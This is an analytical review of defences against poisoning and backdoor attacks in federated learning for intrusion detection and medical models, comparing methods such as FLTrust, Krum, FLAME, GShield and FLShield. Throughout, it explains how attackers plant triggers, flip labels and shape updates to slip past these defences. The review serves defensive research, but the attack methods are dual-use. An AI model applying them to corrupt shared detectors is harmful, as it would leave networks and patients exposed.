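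Other audits have also found errors in intrusion detection datasets. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Rosay, Cheval and colleagues) lists five classes of problems in CICIDS2017, including duplicated features, wrongly identified protocols and doubtful labels. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examines errors in both the 2017 and 2018 datasets. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* observes that practitioners often treat labels as the truth and rarely verify them. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites reports of duplicate and overlapping records and inconsistent labels in UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, so the problems are not confined to one institute's data.

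Corrected versions exist, so these errors need not rule out public data, but rare attacks are still scarce in them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from the corrected CICIDS2017 and removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left 1,715,197 flows. Only 104 were web attacks, 36 were infiltrations and 11 used Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. The paper excluded infiltrations and Heartbleed from its experiments.

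The mismatch between popular datasets and the clients' networks is the harder problem. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, concludes that flaws in these datasets are associated with poor results in operational networks. It adds that datasets from small connected devices transfer poorly to company networks.

An operator could stage a dataset that resembles its clients' networks more closely, but it would have to know what those networks look like. This is probably easiest when every client monitors the same model of device, such as a thermostat that contacts only a few servers and behaves much the same in every home. The manufacturer could record new units in a laboratory, where it has good reason to believe that nobody has tampered with them, and then attack them with known tools. It would have to repeat the recording after each software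 update, because updates change the device's normal traffic. An operator whose clients are a dozen different companies has no similarly easy way to stage representative traffic.

### What papers give the server

Several defences for federated intrusion detection nevertheless assume that the server has labelled flows. In *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025), the server keeps a fixed validation set that no client can see. It computes each client model's F1-score on this set and fits a Weibull distribution to the scores. It then averages the client models that rank highest on the fitted distribution.

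The curve seems to add little. The server ranks clients by their cumulative probability, which always rises with the F1-score, so it keeps the clients with the highest scores. It still has to guess how many to keep, which FedVal avoids. WeiDetect therefore depends heavily on the quality of the validation set.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues write that the server builds this set from "prior knowledge or expert insights". It selects flows that a model classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9. This requires the server to already have labelled flows and a working detector. The rule also favours easy examples. An attack unlike any the detector has learned would rarely pass the threshold, and neither would the unusual benign traffic that distinguishes one network from another.

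In the WeiDetect experiments, three of the 20 clients (15%) were malicious. WeiDetect raised recall on the classes under attack by up to 70% and the shared model's F1-score by 1% to 14% compared with other defences. But the experiments did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is distinguishing attacks from benign traffic. The eight classes used from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are all attacks, the rarest with 9,908 flows, and the model had eight outputs, so it only sorted attacks by type. The other dataset, CIC-Darknet2020, has four classes that describe whether traffic passed through Tor or a VPN, two tools that hide where a connection comes from.

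The server has far more data in VARS-FL, Lakas and Ferrag's method for choosing useful clients. The method assumes that all clients are honest, but it also tests their models on a validation set. This set contains 110,407 labelled flows, 34 times as many as the average client's 3,250, and covers benign traffic and 14 types of attack in the same proportions as the final test. A real operator with that much labelled traffic from its clients' networks could train a good detector on its own and would need the clients less.

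Thein and colleagues consider it a shortcoming that earlier defences need a clean dataset at the server, and they designed theirs to work without one. They assume instead that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

### An attacker that damages its own model

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) report in *BRFID* what a server could learn from a shared validation set. They divided CICIDS2017 among only three clients, one of which was malicious and reversed the labels of some of its training flows. Each client trained a random forest of 100 trees, and the server combined all 300 trees into one forest that classified each flow by vote.

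| Labels reversed | Accuracy of the shared forest | Accuracy of the attacker's own forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The shared forest hardly changed, because the honest clients' 200 trees outvoted the attacker's 100. The attacker's own forest got much worse, and Muallem and colleagues propose that a server could identify malicious clients by looking for such a decline. As they say, the server would not need access to the clients' data, but it would need labelled data of its own. In the experiment, that data came from the same dataset as the clients' flows.

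The size of that dataset also matters. On 100 validation flows, the attacker's forest would make about 16 mistakes at the highest level of poisoning, two or three at 40%, and usually none at 20%. Heavy poisoning is therefore the easiest to detect, but in this experiment even the heaviest did not harm the shared forest.

The honest clients' forests were also more than 99.8% accurate, so any drop stood out. Across real networks, an honest client may do badly on the server's flows because its own traffic is different. The random forest that fell below 40% on another network's data did far worse than this attacker, although it had not been poisoned.

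The experiment ran only once, and the result at 60% is puzzling. If a client reverses 60% of its labels at random, most of its flows have the wrong label, so a forest trained on them should be wrong more often than right. An accuracy of 84% suggests that the procedure differed from the description. Muallem and colleagues acknowledge that voting protects the shared model in a way that FedAvg does not, and they plan to test FedAvg next.

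### FLTrust with a clean set of flows

Tusar and Sazid tested how much a root dataset helps when the server really has one. They argue that earlier studies made defences look better than they are, for instance by taking the root examples from the clients' own data, reporting a single run or giving the defence the trigger. Their server had at least 1,024 flows that no client held. They repeated each experiment with six random seeds because results can vary a great deal between seeds.

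Ten clients with different mixes of traffic trained a small neural network. In the main experiments, up to two of them were malicious. The malicious clients reversed the direction of their updates and planted a backdoor, which makes the detector classify an attack as benign when a trigger adds a fixed amount to some of the flow's features. Besides FLTrust, the experiments included RepGuard, which is Tusar and Sazid's own defence. RepGuard's server trains a model on the root dataset and gives higher scores to clients whose models process the root flows similarly to the server's model and classify them correctly. Each cell gives the macro-F1, then the attack success rate, both with a strong trigger.

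| Dataset | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.296 / 0.950 | 0.626 / 0.930 | 0.683 / 0.967 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | – / 0.33 | 0.299 / about 1 | 0.349 / about 1 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 0.123 / 0.999 | 0.171 / 0.586 | 0.179 / 0.570 |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, FLTrust raised the macro-F1 from 0.296 to 0.626, but its root dataset did almost nothing against the backdoor, which still worked 93% of the time. This fits the way FLTrust scores updates. It rejects reversed updates, but a backdoored update that also fits clean flows well can point in much the same direction as $g_0$.

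Backdoors rarely worked against FLTrust in Cao and colleagues' tests, but those attackers relied on multiplying their updates, which FLTrust cancels by rescaling. Tusar and Sazid do not describe attackers multiplying their updates.

The results varied between datasets. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 0.999 to 0.586, a statistically significant improvement, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Macro-F1 was low for every method on this dataset, partly because some attack types are very rare. Worms, for example, had only five flows. On NF-ToN-IoT, the backdoor succeeded more often against the defences than against FedAvg, which Tusar and Sazid attribute to FedAvg's model being a weak classifier.

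The number of attackers also mattered. In a further test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with a weaker trigger, FLTrust lowered the backdoor's success rate from 0.84 to 0.67 when one client in ten was malicious. With two malicious clients, the rate was 0.98 under FLTrust, 0.94 under FedAvg and 0.68 under RepGuard. However, RepGuard must be given the maximum number of attackers. When this is set to two in ten, it keeps only six clients, so it drops at least two honest ones in every round.

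#### The size of the trigger

Tusar and Sazid then changed only the size of the trigger, which is presumably measured in standard deviations because the features were standardised. At a size of 0.5, the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time against FedAvg, 23% against FLTrust and 10% against RepGuard. At 2 and above, it succeeded almost every time against all three. A defence may therefore force an attacker to use a larger and more conspicuous trigger. In real traffic, an attacker can lengthen a connection by waiting or enlarge it by padding, but cannot change every feature freely without breaking the attack.

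Some of the successes with large triggers may not be due to poisoning. Spelter and colleagues found that clean detectors are often very sensitive to changes in single features. In one of their poisoned models, a change of about 0.5 in a feature not used for the poisoning caused 80% of attacks to be classified as benign. Tusar and Sazid do not report how often their trigger evades an unpoisoned detector, so it is unclear how much of the 93% a perfect defence against poisoning could have prevented.

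#### Telling the server the trigger

In another experiment, Tusar and Sazid gave RepGuard the attacker's exact trigger. The server added it to root flows and penalised clients whose models then classified those flows as benign. The backdoor's success fell from 0.49 to 0.12, with almost no change in macro-F1. The server had a clean dataset in both cases, so the drop came from having the trigger. A real server would not have it, and Tusar and Sazid present the result only as an upper limit.

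The root dataset contributed something on its own. RepGuard includes the server's update in the average, and without this step the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Cao and colleagues had found that including the server's update did harm, but their server had only 100 examples.

This is a small preprint by two researchers that tests one small neural network and one kind of trigger. The results also vary widely between runs. An early version with three seeds showed a large advantage for one variant of RepGuard on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 that was no longer statistically significant with six seeds. The exact success rates may therefore not hold elsewhere. But the finding that a clean set gives only limited protection against backdoors is unlikely to result from a poor root dataset, because the root flows came from the same datasets as the clients' flows and had the same categories of attack.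 An operator could not expect such a close match from public data or a laboratory.

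## Defences that compare the clients' updates with one another

A server without a root dataset can still compare the clients' updates with one another and treat agreement among them as the reference. Researchers tried this before they tried root datasets. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues published the Krum rule in 2017, and Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed the trimmed mean and the median in 2018. Researchers now mostly use these three rules as baselines, as FLTrust's inventors did, although some recent defences still include a trimmed mean.

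### Krum, trimmed mean and median

Krum picks one client's update and uses it for the whole federation. The server first has to assume a number of attackers, $f$. For each of the $n$ clients, it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates that are closest to that client's and adds up the squared distances:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of nearest neighbours. The server uses only the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead.

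Nayak's defence uses the trimmed mean. If the server expects k attackers, it drops the k highest and k lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median also treats each parameter separately, but takes only the middle value.

Suppose five hospitals send updates for a single parameter. Three ordinary hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A specialist centre, which is honest but treats patients the others rarely see, sends 3.0. The fifth hospital is malicious and sends 0.7. When configured for one attacker, Krum compares each update with the two closest to it.

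| Hospital | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| Specialist | 3.0 | 3.61 + 4.00 = 7.61 |
| Attacker | 0.7 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |

In Krum, a lower score marks an update as more trustworthy, so the attacker's update rates far better than the specialist's. Krum selects the update of 1.0. Trimming one value at each end removes both the attacker's update and the specialist's, and the other three average 1.0. The median is also 1.0.

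The average of the four honest updates is 1.5, so all three rules miss it by 0.5. Plain averaging, with the attacker included, gives 1.34, which is closer. The rules help only if the attacker sends a more extreme update. If it sends −6.5, the plain average drops to −0.1, while all three rules still give 1.0. The rules limit what an attacker can do, but they also exclude the specialist's update in every round, even when nobody attacks.

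### Honest majority, similar clients

These defences replace the root dataset with two assumptions. One is that most clients are honest. Krum's guarantee needs at least $2f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so a federation of five can tolerate one and a federation of ten can tolerate three. The trimmed mean has no values left to average if it is set to tolerate half the clients being malicious, and a malicious majority can control the median.

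These defences also assume that honest clients send similar updates. The more those updates differ, the further an attacker's update can deviate without being rejected. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker computes the average of the honest updates, chooses a harmful direction, and moves as far from the average in that direction as the server's rule allows. A rule loose enough to accept a specialist centre's unusual updates also lets the attacker move further.

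A better rule cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose the server knows that exactly one of the five hospitals is malicious. The honest average is 1.5 if that hospital sent 0.7, and 0.925 if it sent 3.0. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The best compromise is about 1.21, which is wrong by almost 0.29 either way.

The argument works for any number of clients. Let $\zeta$ be the spread of the honest updates, measured as their root-mean-square distance from their own average. For any rule that sees only the updates, there is a case in which the result misses the honest average by at least

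$$\frac{\zeta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

To see why, let $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send a number $D$. The honest average is 0 if the $f$ clients are attackers, but $fD/(n-f)$ if they are specialists and the attackers are among the clients that sent 0. The server sees the same updates in both cases, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between the two averages. Writing $D$ in terms of the honest clients' spread in the specialist case gives the formula.

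The result assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, that the server has no information besides one round of updates, and that the attackers choose the most confusing values. A root dataset helps because it gives the server other evidence about whether the 3.0 is reasonable. If honest clients all send the same update, $\zeta$ is zero and the unavoidable error disappears. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a related result in 2022 for whole training runs. In the worst case, the remaining error is proportional to the share of malicious clients and to the square of the honest clients' spread, and more rounds of training do not remove it.

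### Clustering, clipping and noise

The three simple rules do badly against backdoors. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) argue in *FLAME* that a backdoored update can differ from honest ones in direction or length, or can escape detection by differing very little in either. Their defence has a step for each case.

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of client models and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. It requires a group to contain more than half of the clients, and discards every model outside that group.
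2. The server computes the length of every update, including those it has discarded, and takes the median length, $S_t$. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than $S_t$.
3. The server averages the remaining updates with equal weights and adds random noise to each parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of $\lambda S_t$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the strength of protection.

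The noise is meant to remove whatever is left of a backdoor. Noise alone can do this, but the amount needed makes the model much less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on traffic from small connected devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. With noise alone, the backdoor disappeared completely only at a noise level of 0.10, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. When they also used filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%.

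The table compares defences against an attack that trains a backdoored model while keeping it close to honest clients' models. The device traffic came from 78 devices of 24 types, and the backdoors made the detector accept traffic from the Mirai malware family. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Defence | Device traffic: backdoor success | Device traffic: accuracy | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
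|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 81.9 | 89.8 |
| Krum | 100 | 84.0 | 100 | 56.7 |
| Median | 0 | 87.7 | 0 | 50.1 |
| Clipping and noise only | 14.8 | 82.3 | 0 | 78.9 |
| FLAME | 0 | 99.8 | 0 | 91.9 |

Compared with no defence, Krum lowered accuracy on both datasets and made the backdoor more successful on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that attackers who follow the same recipe send similar updates, and Krum favours updates that are close to others. The median stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy.

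FLAME's filter is less reliable than the table suggests. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated them from the honest clients. By Nguyen and colleagues' measures, only about 6% of the models the filter rejected were poisoned, and only a third of those it accepted were honest, so filtering raised the malicious share from 40% to about two-thirds. The backdoor still failed, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the noise. An attacker that keeps its update close to the honest ones also weakens its backdoor.

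The FLAME paper proves that the noise removes backdoors for linear models, but relies on experiments for neural networks. The experiments also confirm that the defence needs an honest majority, as it failed once more than half of the clients were malicious.

FLAME does not explicitly assume that clients are similar, and Nguyen and colleagues present this as an advantage. When they made the clients' CIFAR-10 data very different, the filter stopped recognising poisoned models, but the backdoor still failed and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. However, they measured this when the shared model was already nearly finished. An honest client that FLAME excludes or clips at that stage has already contributed most of what it can, so the test provides little evidence about a specialist that is excluded or clipped from the start.

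This could happen with the five hospitals. All five updates point in the same direction, so the filter would admit them all. The median length is 1.0, so the server would shorten the specialist's update from 3.0 to 1.0. The average would then be 0.92 before any noise is added, which is further from the honest average of 1.5 than the result of any of the three simple rules.

### Inspecting the models

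DeepSight (2022) tries to work out what kind of data each client trained on, using two tests that need no real data. The server measures how much training changed the part of the model that produces each label, because a client with many examples of a label changes that part more. It also feeds random inputs to each client's model and compares the outputs with those of the shared model.

The server then groups clients that seem to have similar training data and excludes groups in which too many models appear to have trained on only a few labels. The reasoning is that an attacker must train heavily on examples with the backdoor's target label to make the backdoor strong, and that mixing in enough ordinary data to look normal weakens it. Like FLAME, DeepSight shortens long updates. It was also tested on device traffic.

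Checking each update for signs of varied data improves on comparing distances, since two honest clients can send different updates that both show these signs. But some honest clients have only a few labels, so their updates may lack them.

### Clients that see only attacks

Thein and colleagues observe that some clients may have only attack traffic and others only normal traffic, which creates this problem. A gateway that has recorded nothing but ransomware sends an update that pushes the model towards raising alarms. If most of the other gateways have recorded only ordinary traffic, their updates push it the other way. The ransomware gateway is then in the same position as the specialist centre. Krum gives it a high score, the trimmed mean cuts off its most distinctive values, and FLAME may leave it outside the main group. DeepSight counts its single label as a warning sign, although the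 effect depends on which other clients end up in its group.

The defence could therefore discard the only update that trains the model to recognise ransomware. It could also miss a malicious gateway that relabels a few attacks as benign, because that gateway's update would look much like those from clients that have never seen an attack.

FLAME's good results on device traffic came from tests with an anomaly detector, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else. Honest clients are supposed to train such a detector on normal traffic only. A client whose recordings consist of attacks would teach the model that attacks are normal, which is what an attacker wants, so the server is right to exclude it even if it is honest. Excluding an honest client with such recordings becomes a problem when the detector learns from labelled examples of both attacks and benign traffic,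 a case those tests did not cover.

### Learning a baseline from the first rounds

*GShield*, published in December 2025, tries to avoid the need for clients to be similar by measuring how much honest clients normally differ. The server assumes that there are no attackers in the first few rounds, which the paper calls safe rounds. In each of these rounds, it takes the last layer of every client's update, computes how closely the updates agree in direction, and splits the clients into two groups. It treats the larger and denser group as normal and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarity scores.

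After the safe rounds, the server computes a score for each client in the same way and accepts the client if

$$\frac{|\mathrm{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

where $z_\alpha$ is a threshold. If honest clients scored 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold were 2, the server would accept scores between 0.4 and 0.8. It would reject a client at 0.9 for agreeing too well, which could help against attackers that copy one another.

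In the experiments, half of the 50 clients contributed to each round. Malicious clients relabelled one class of their data as another. The table shows the percentage of the relabelled class that the shared model still recognised after five safe rounds. The WeiDetect paper also used the two traffic datasets, CIC-Darknet2020 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
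|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 5% | 36.1 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 10% | 60.2 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 74.8 | 88.4 |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 5% | 86.3 | 84.2 | 67.8 | 85.3 | 91.1 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 25% | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |

With a quarter of clients malicious, the models protected by the older defences recognised almost none of the attacked class on CIC-Darknet2020 and little more than half on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The overall scores did not reflect this damage. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the model protected by FLAME had an overall F1-score of 0.974 but missed 45% of the attacked class.

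These are the inventors' own comparisons, though, and some of the numbers are strange. On CIC-Darknet2020, every method did better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, so chance probably plays a large part. The paper's headline gain of 43 to 65 percentage points comes from that dataset with 5% malicious clients, while the gain on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 at the same percentage was 5 to 23 points. The paper's text also reports an improvement of about 412% on clothing images with 25% malicious clients, but its table lists 92.3% for GShield and between 80.5% and 88.8% for the other methods.

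The more basic problem is that the server needs between five and 15 safe rounds in place of clean data. The experiments supplied these by adding malicious clients only afterwards. This design suits attackers who join later or wait, but not a hospital whose archive already contains altered labels or a network that an intruder entered before training began. Splitting the clients into two groups gives some protection, since a few early attackers may land in the smaller group, but the experiments did not test this.

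A server operator could try to make the first rounds safe, for example by having auditors check each member's software and a sample of its labels. Auditing a dozen hospitals this way would be a large job, and an auditor who could certify the labels could probably also assemble a hundred clean scans for a validation set. The baseline may also become outdated, because GShield learns it early in training, when the model is still changing quickly. The GShield paper leaves a self-updating baseline to future work, along with backdoors and attackers who know about the defence.

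### Six signals for brain scans

OptiGradTrust, a defence published by Karami and colleagues in June 2026, combines six measurements of each update. Three need no data at the server: the update's length, the consistency of its signs and its similarity to the other clients' updates. A fourth comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical updates and therefore reconstructs unusual ones badly.

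The other two measurements use validation data at the server. One is the cosine similarity between the client's update and a reference update, as in FLTrust. The other is an estimate of the client's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each participant adds to a joint result. The server estimates it by combining the updates of different groups of clients and checking the loss on its own data. OptiGradTrust therefore still needs a root dataset.

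Karami and colleagues' tests suggest that the defence depends heavily on that dataset. They simulated ten hospitals with a public set of 6,983 Alzheimer's scans and had 40% of the clients multiply their updates by 20. The full defence reached an accuracy of 89.13%, which fell to 78.97% without the Shapley estimates. Plain averaging with no defence reached 78.81%. The measurements that compare updates were good at identifying the attackers in this test, but they barely improved the model's accuracy. This was a single run, so the exact difference may not hold.

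In another run, one malicious client had the highest Shapley value throughout. Its local data happened to resemble the test data, so its update appeared useful. An attacker with good data can therefore fool a server that scores clients on their usefulness.

Detection varied with the attack. On the OASIS scans, the F1-score for identifying malicious clients was 0.98 when they multiplied their updates by 30, but 0.38 both when they reversed their updates and when they flipped labels. The 0.98 is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 0.63 for what appears to be the same test.

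Karami and colleagues stress that accuracy held up when detection failed. In their repeated runs on the Alzheimer's scans, accuracy stayed at about 64%, but it did so equally well under plain averaging with no defence. It also barely changed when 60% of clients reversed their updates, which should have pushed training in the wrong direction unless the defence was remarkably effective. The attacks probably had little effect in this set-up, and if so, the results cannot show whether the defence protects the model.

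On OASIS, with reversed updates, Krum reached an average accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 68.1% for plain averaging. Krum keeps one update out of ten, which discards most of the information in a federation where each hospital has about 44 scans. The test set contained only about 87 scans and the results varied a lot between runs, so this comparison is weak evidence. Under the other three attacks, Krum's accuracy was within about two percentage points of plain averaging. The paper also reports figures for FLAME, but describes FLAME as a 2022 method for multi-device environments. That method comes from a different publication, so it is unclear which FLAME the researchers tested.

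In the OASIS tests, Karami and colleagues used a fixed detector from their earlier benchmark experiments instead of training a new one on the first trusted rounds, because eight rounds were too few to train one. A real federation would have to find such a detector. Karami and colleagues also tested attackers who behave well for 12 rounds and then multiply their updates by 20. Final accuracy was 64.3% both with and without the defence.

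### Easy data and weak attacks

Problems like these are common in research on poisoning defences. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and found that about 30% relied only on MNIST. Models learn its digits so easily that many attacks fail even without a defence. About half of the papers gave all clients similar data, which makes attackers easier to spot. About 40% used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels, which earlier work had shown to be weak.

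GShield's tests avoid two of these faults by using other datasets and giving clients different mixes of classes, but label flipping is the only attack they include. Karami and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks. An attacker that knew how the autoencoder worked reduced the detection score from 57.9% to 33.1%. FLAME was also tested against several attacks designed to evade it.

Only 4% of the surveyed papers measured how well the model worked for individual clients. This omission matters a lot for defences that compare updates, because their errors fall on unusual clients. If one of five hospitals is a specialist centre and the defence ignores its updates, the shared model may do well on most of the test data but badly on that hospital's patients, and an average over all patients would barely show the problem.

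Khan and colleagues also suggest that poisoning may be a smaller problem than the literature implies. They simulated training a language model with 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as clients. When a realistically small share of the clients were malicious, the attack had no effect, even with plain averaging. This agrees with earlier work by Shejwalkar and colleagues, in which a simple cap on the length of updates did about as well as more elaborate rules. Virat Shejwalkar co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

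The reply is much weaker for a consortium of five or ten hospitals or banks, because a single attacker makes up 10–20% of the members. Suppose the server limits each client's update for a parameter to between −1.5 and 1.5. An attacker can then change its own update by at most 3.0. If clients have equal weights, that changes the average by at most 0.003 among 1,000 clients, but by as much as 0.6 among five hospitals, in a round where most honest updates are about 1.0.

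The unavoidable error from heterogeneity also shrinks as the federation grows, provided the number of attackers stays the same. With one attacker, the formula gives an error of 0.29 times the honest clients' spread for five clients, 0.18 for ten and 0.016 for 1,000. A consortium of ten hospitals may have only one children's hospital, whereas a large federation is more likely to contain several clients of each unusual kind, whose updates would look less anomalous because they resemble one another.

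One advantage of small consortia is that every member usually takes part in every round, so the server can compare each client's updates with its earlier ones. FLDetector, one of the defences that Khan and colleagues examined, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and from changes in the shared model, and flags the client if its updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. A specialist centre that sends unusual but predictable updates should pass this test, whereas Krum would reject it every time. But an attacker can also try to be predictable, and Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically to evade FLDetector.

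## Defences that ask the clients to do the validation

Hospitals have the labelled scans that their server lacks, and those scans come from the patients and machines the model is meant for. The server can therefore send models to its clients, the hospitals, to test on their own scans, so no patient record has to leave a hospital. But the server then depends on the clients' reports, and some of those may come from attackers.

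### Voting on the shared model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lets the clients vote on each new version of the shared model. The server combines the updates as usual, then picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model along with about 20 earlier ones that passed the same vote.

1. It runs every model on its own labelled examples. For each class, it records how often the model misses that class and how often the model wrongly assigns other examples to it.
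2. It works out how much these error rates changed from each model to the next. In honest training they usually change only a little per round.
3. It checks whether the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones. If so, it votes to reject the new model.

If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

Suppose the model's error rate on a hospital's tumour scans has changed by less than one percentage point in each of the last 20 rounds, then jumps by six points. The hospital votes to reject the update, even though it does not know the attacker's trigger. The method catches a backdoor only if planting it also changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs.

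In the experiments it usually did. On CIFAR-10, the attacker taught the model to label cars in front of a striped background as birds, and no validator had such pictures. When five votes were enough to reject a model, the clients caught every attack in the main tests and rejected only 2–3% of good models. On FEMNIST, with 3,550 clients, they caught every attack and rejected no good models. A server that judged CIFAR-10 models alone, using between 1% and 10% of all the data, also caught every attack but rejected 11–19% of good models. Part of the clients' advantage probably comes from having ten validators instead of one.

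Detection depends heavily on the length of the history. With ten earlier models instead of 20, the clients missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, they missed up to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The tested attacks replaced the model in a single round. An attacker who planted the backdoor over many rounds might never change the error rates enough to be noticed, and each model that passed would join the history used to judge the next.

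### Testing blends of updates

BaFFLe can detect that a round went wrong but can't identify the client responsible. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker could spoil every round, so the server would reject every model and training would stop. In a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, one malicious hospital could do this. Sending out each client's model separately would reveal the culprit, but a malicious validator might use a model to reconstruct the data it was trained on. *FLShield* calls the choice between validating combined and individual models the "validation subject dilemma", and the problem of lying validators the "validation integrity dilemma".

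They respond to the first by testing blends. For each client $i$, the server builds the model

$$E_i = w_t + (1-\tau)\,\Delta_i + \tau\,\bar\Delta_i$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\Delta_i$ is the client's update. $\bar\Delta_i$ is an average of the other clients' updates, weighted by direction as in FLTrust but with $\Delta_i$ as the reference. With $\tau$ at 0.75, a quarter of the change comes from client $i$. In a second version, for larger federations, the server groups similar updates and averages each group.

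Randomly chosen clients then test the blends. For every class, each client reports how much a blend lowers the loss compared with the current shared model. The server discards outlying reports and averages the rest. It then scores each blend by its worst class, because an attack on one class would barely affect an average over all classes. It keeps the better-scoring half of the blends and averages the individual updates that went into them, after scaling down any that are too large.

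The table shows the percentage of examples from an attacked class that the final model classified correctly when 40% of clients relabelled that class. The last column shows plain averaging with every malicious update removed, and the ranges cover the two versions of FLShield.

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | FLTrust | FLShield | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 37 | 42 | 60 | 81–84 | 82 |
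| CIFAR-10 | 51 | 49 | 57 | 81–84 | 84 |
| Consumer loans | 48 | 82 | 89 | 97–98 | 96 |

FLShield also cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 66% to below 2%, compared with 20% for FLTrust. The validators could detect the attack without having the trigger because the attack noticeably raised the loss on clean data. The backdoor worked only if the attacker put at least about eight poisoned examples into each training batch of 64, which left fewer ordinary examples to learn from. Accuracy was too coarse to show such differences. In a label-flipping test, the model recognised 89% of the attacked class when validators reported loss, but only 25% when they reported accuracy.

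Keeping only half the blends discards many honest updates when few clients are malicious. With ten clients and one attacker, the server discards at least four honest updates in every round, and a specialist centre's update could be among them each time.

*SpyShield* (Elgharieb, Alexan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme. The server mixes each client's model with those of two or three others and sends the mixture to a client outside that group for testing. It repeats this with different groups and testers. The server then ignores the half of the testers who reported the worst average scores, and uses the remaining reports to drop the half of the clients whose models scored worst.

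On Fashion-MNIST, the best of SpyShield's four configurations always beat the older rules, but which configuration was best depended on the attack. When 40 of 100 clients sent random numbers as their models, accuracy was about 0.88 if testers reported loss and 0.67 if they reported accuracy. With three such clients among 30, reporting accuracy gave the best result, 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the trimmed mean, and both configurations that used loss stayed below 0.75. An operator would have to choose a configuration without knowing which attack to expect. Elgharieb and colleagues also recorded the best accuracy from any of 250 rounds, so their figures would not show a later collapse.

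### Reviewers who sat out the round

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, skip the blending. Some clients train in each round, and the server sends their individual updates to an equal number of clients that did not. Each reviewer computes the loss that every update produces on its own training data and ranks the updates. It also estimates how many are poisoned by counting those whose loss exceeds

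$$\mathrm{median} + k \times \mathrm{MAD}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}$ is the median distance of the losses from their median, and $k$ is normally 1. The server takes the median of the reviewers' counts. If that is three, each reviewer in effect votes against the three updates it ranked worst, and the server removes the three with the most votes.

In the main test, 20% of clients sent the reverse of the average update at five times its length. Purchase-100 contains shopping records, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. ARFED is an earlier defence that removes outlying updates. The figures are accuracies in percent.

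| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, attacked | ARFED, attacked | FedReview, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 85.5 | 0.4 | 50.0 | 83.0 |
| EMNIST | 81.1 | 2.1 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 66.2 | 84.6 |
| FEMNIST | 62.5 | 3.4 | 51.4 | 56.5 |

These results are good, but the attack is crude, and Zheng and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks.

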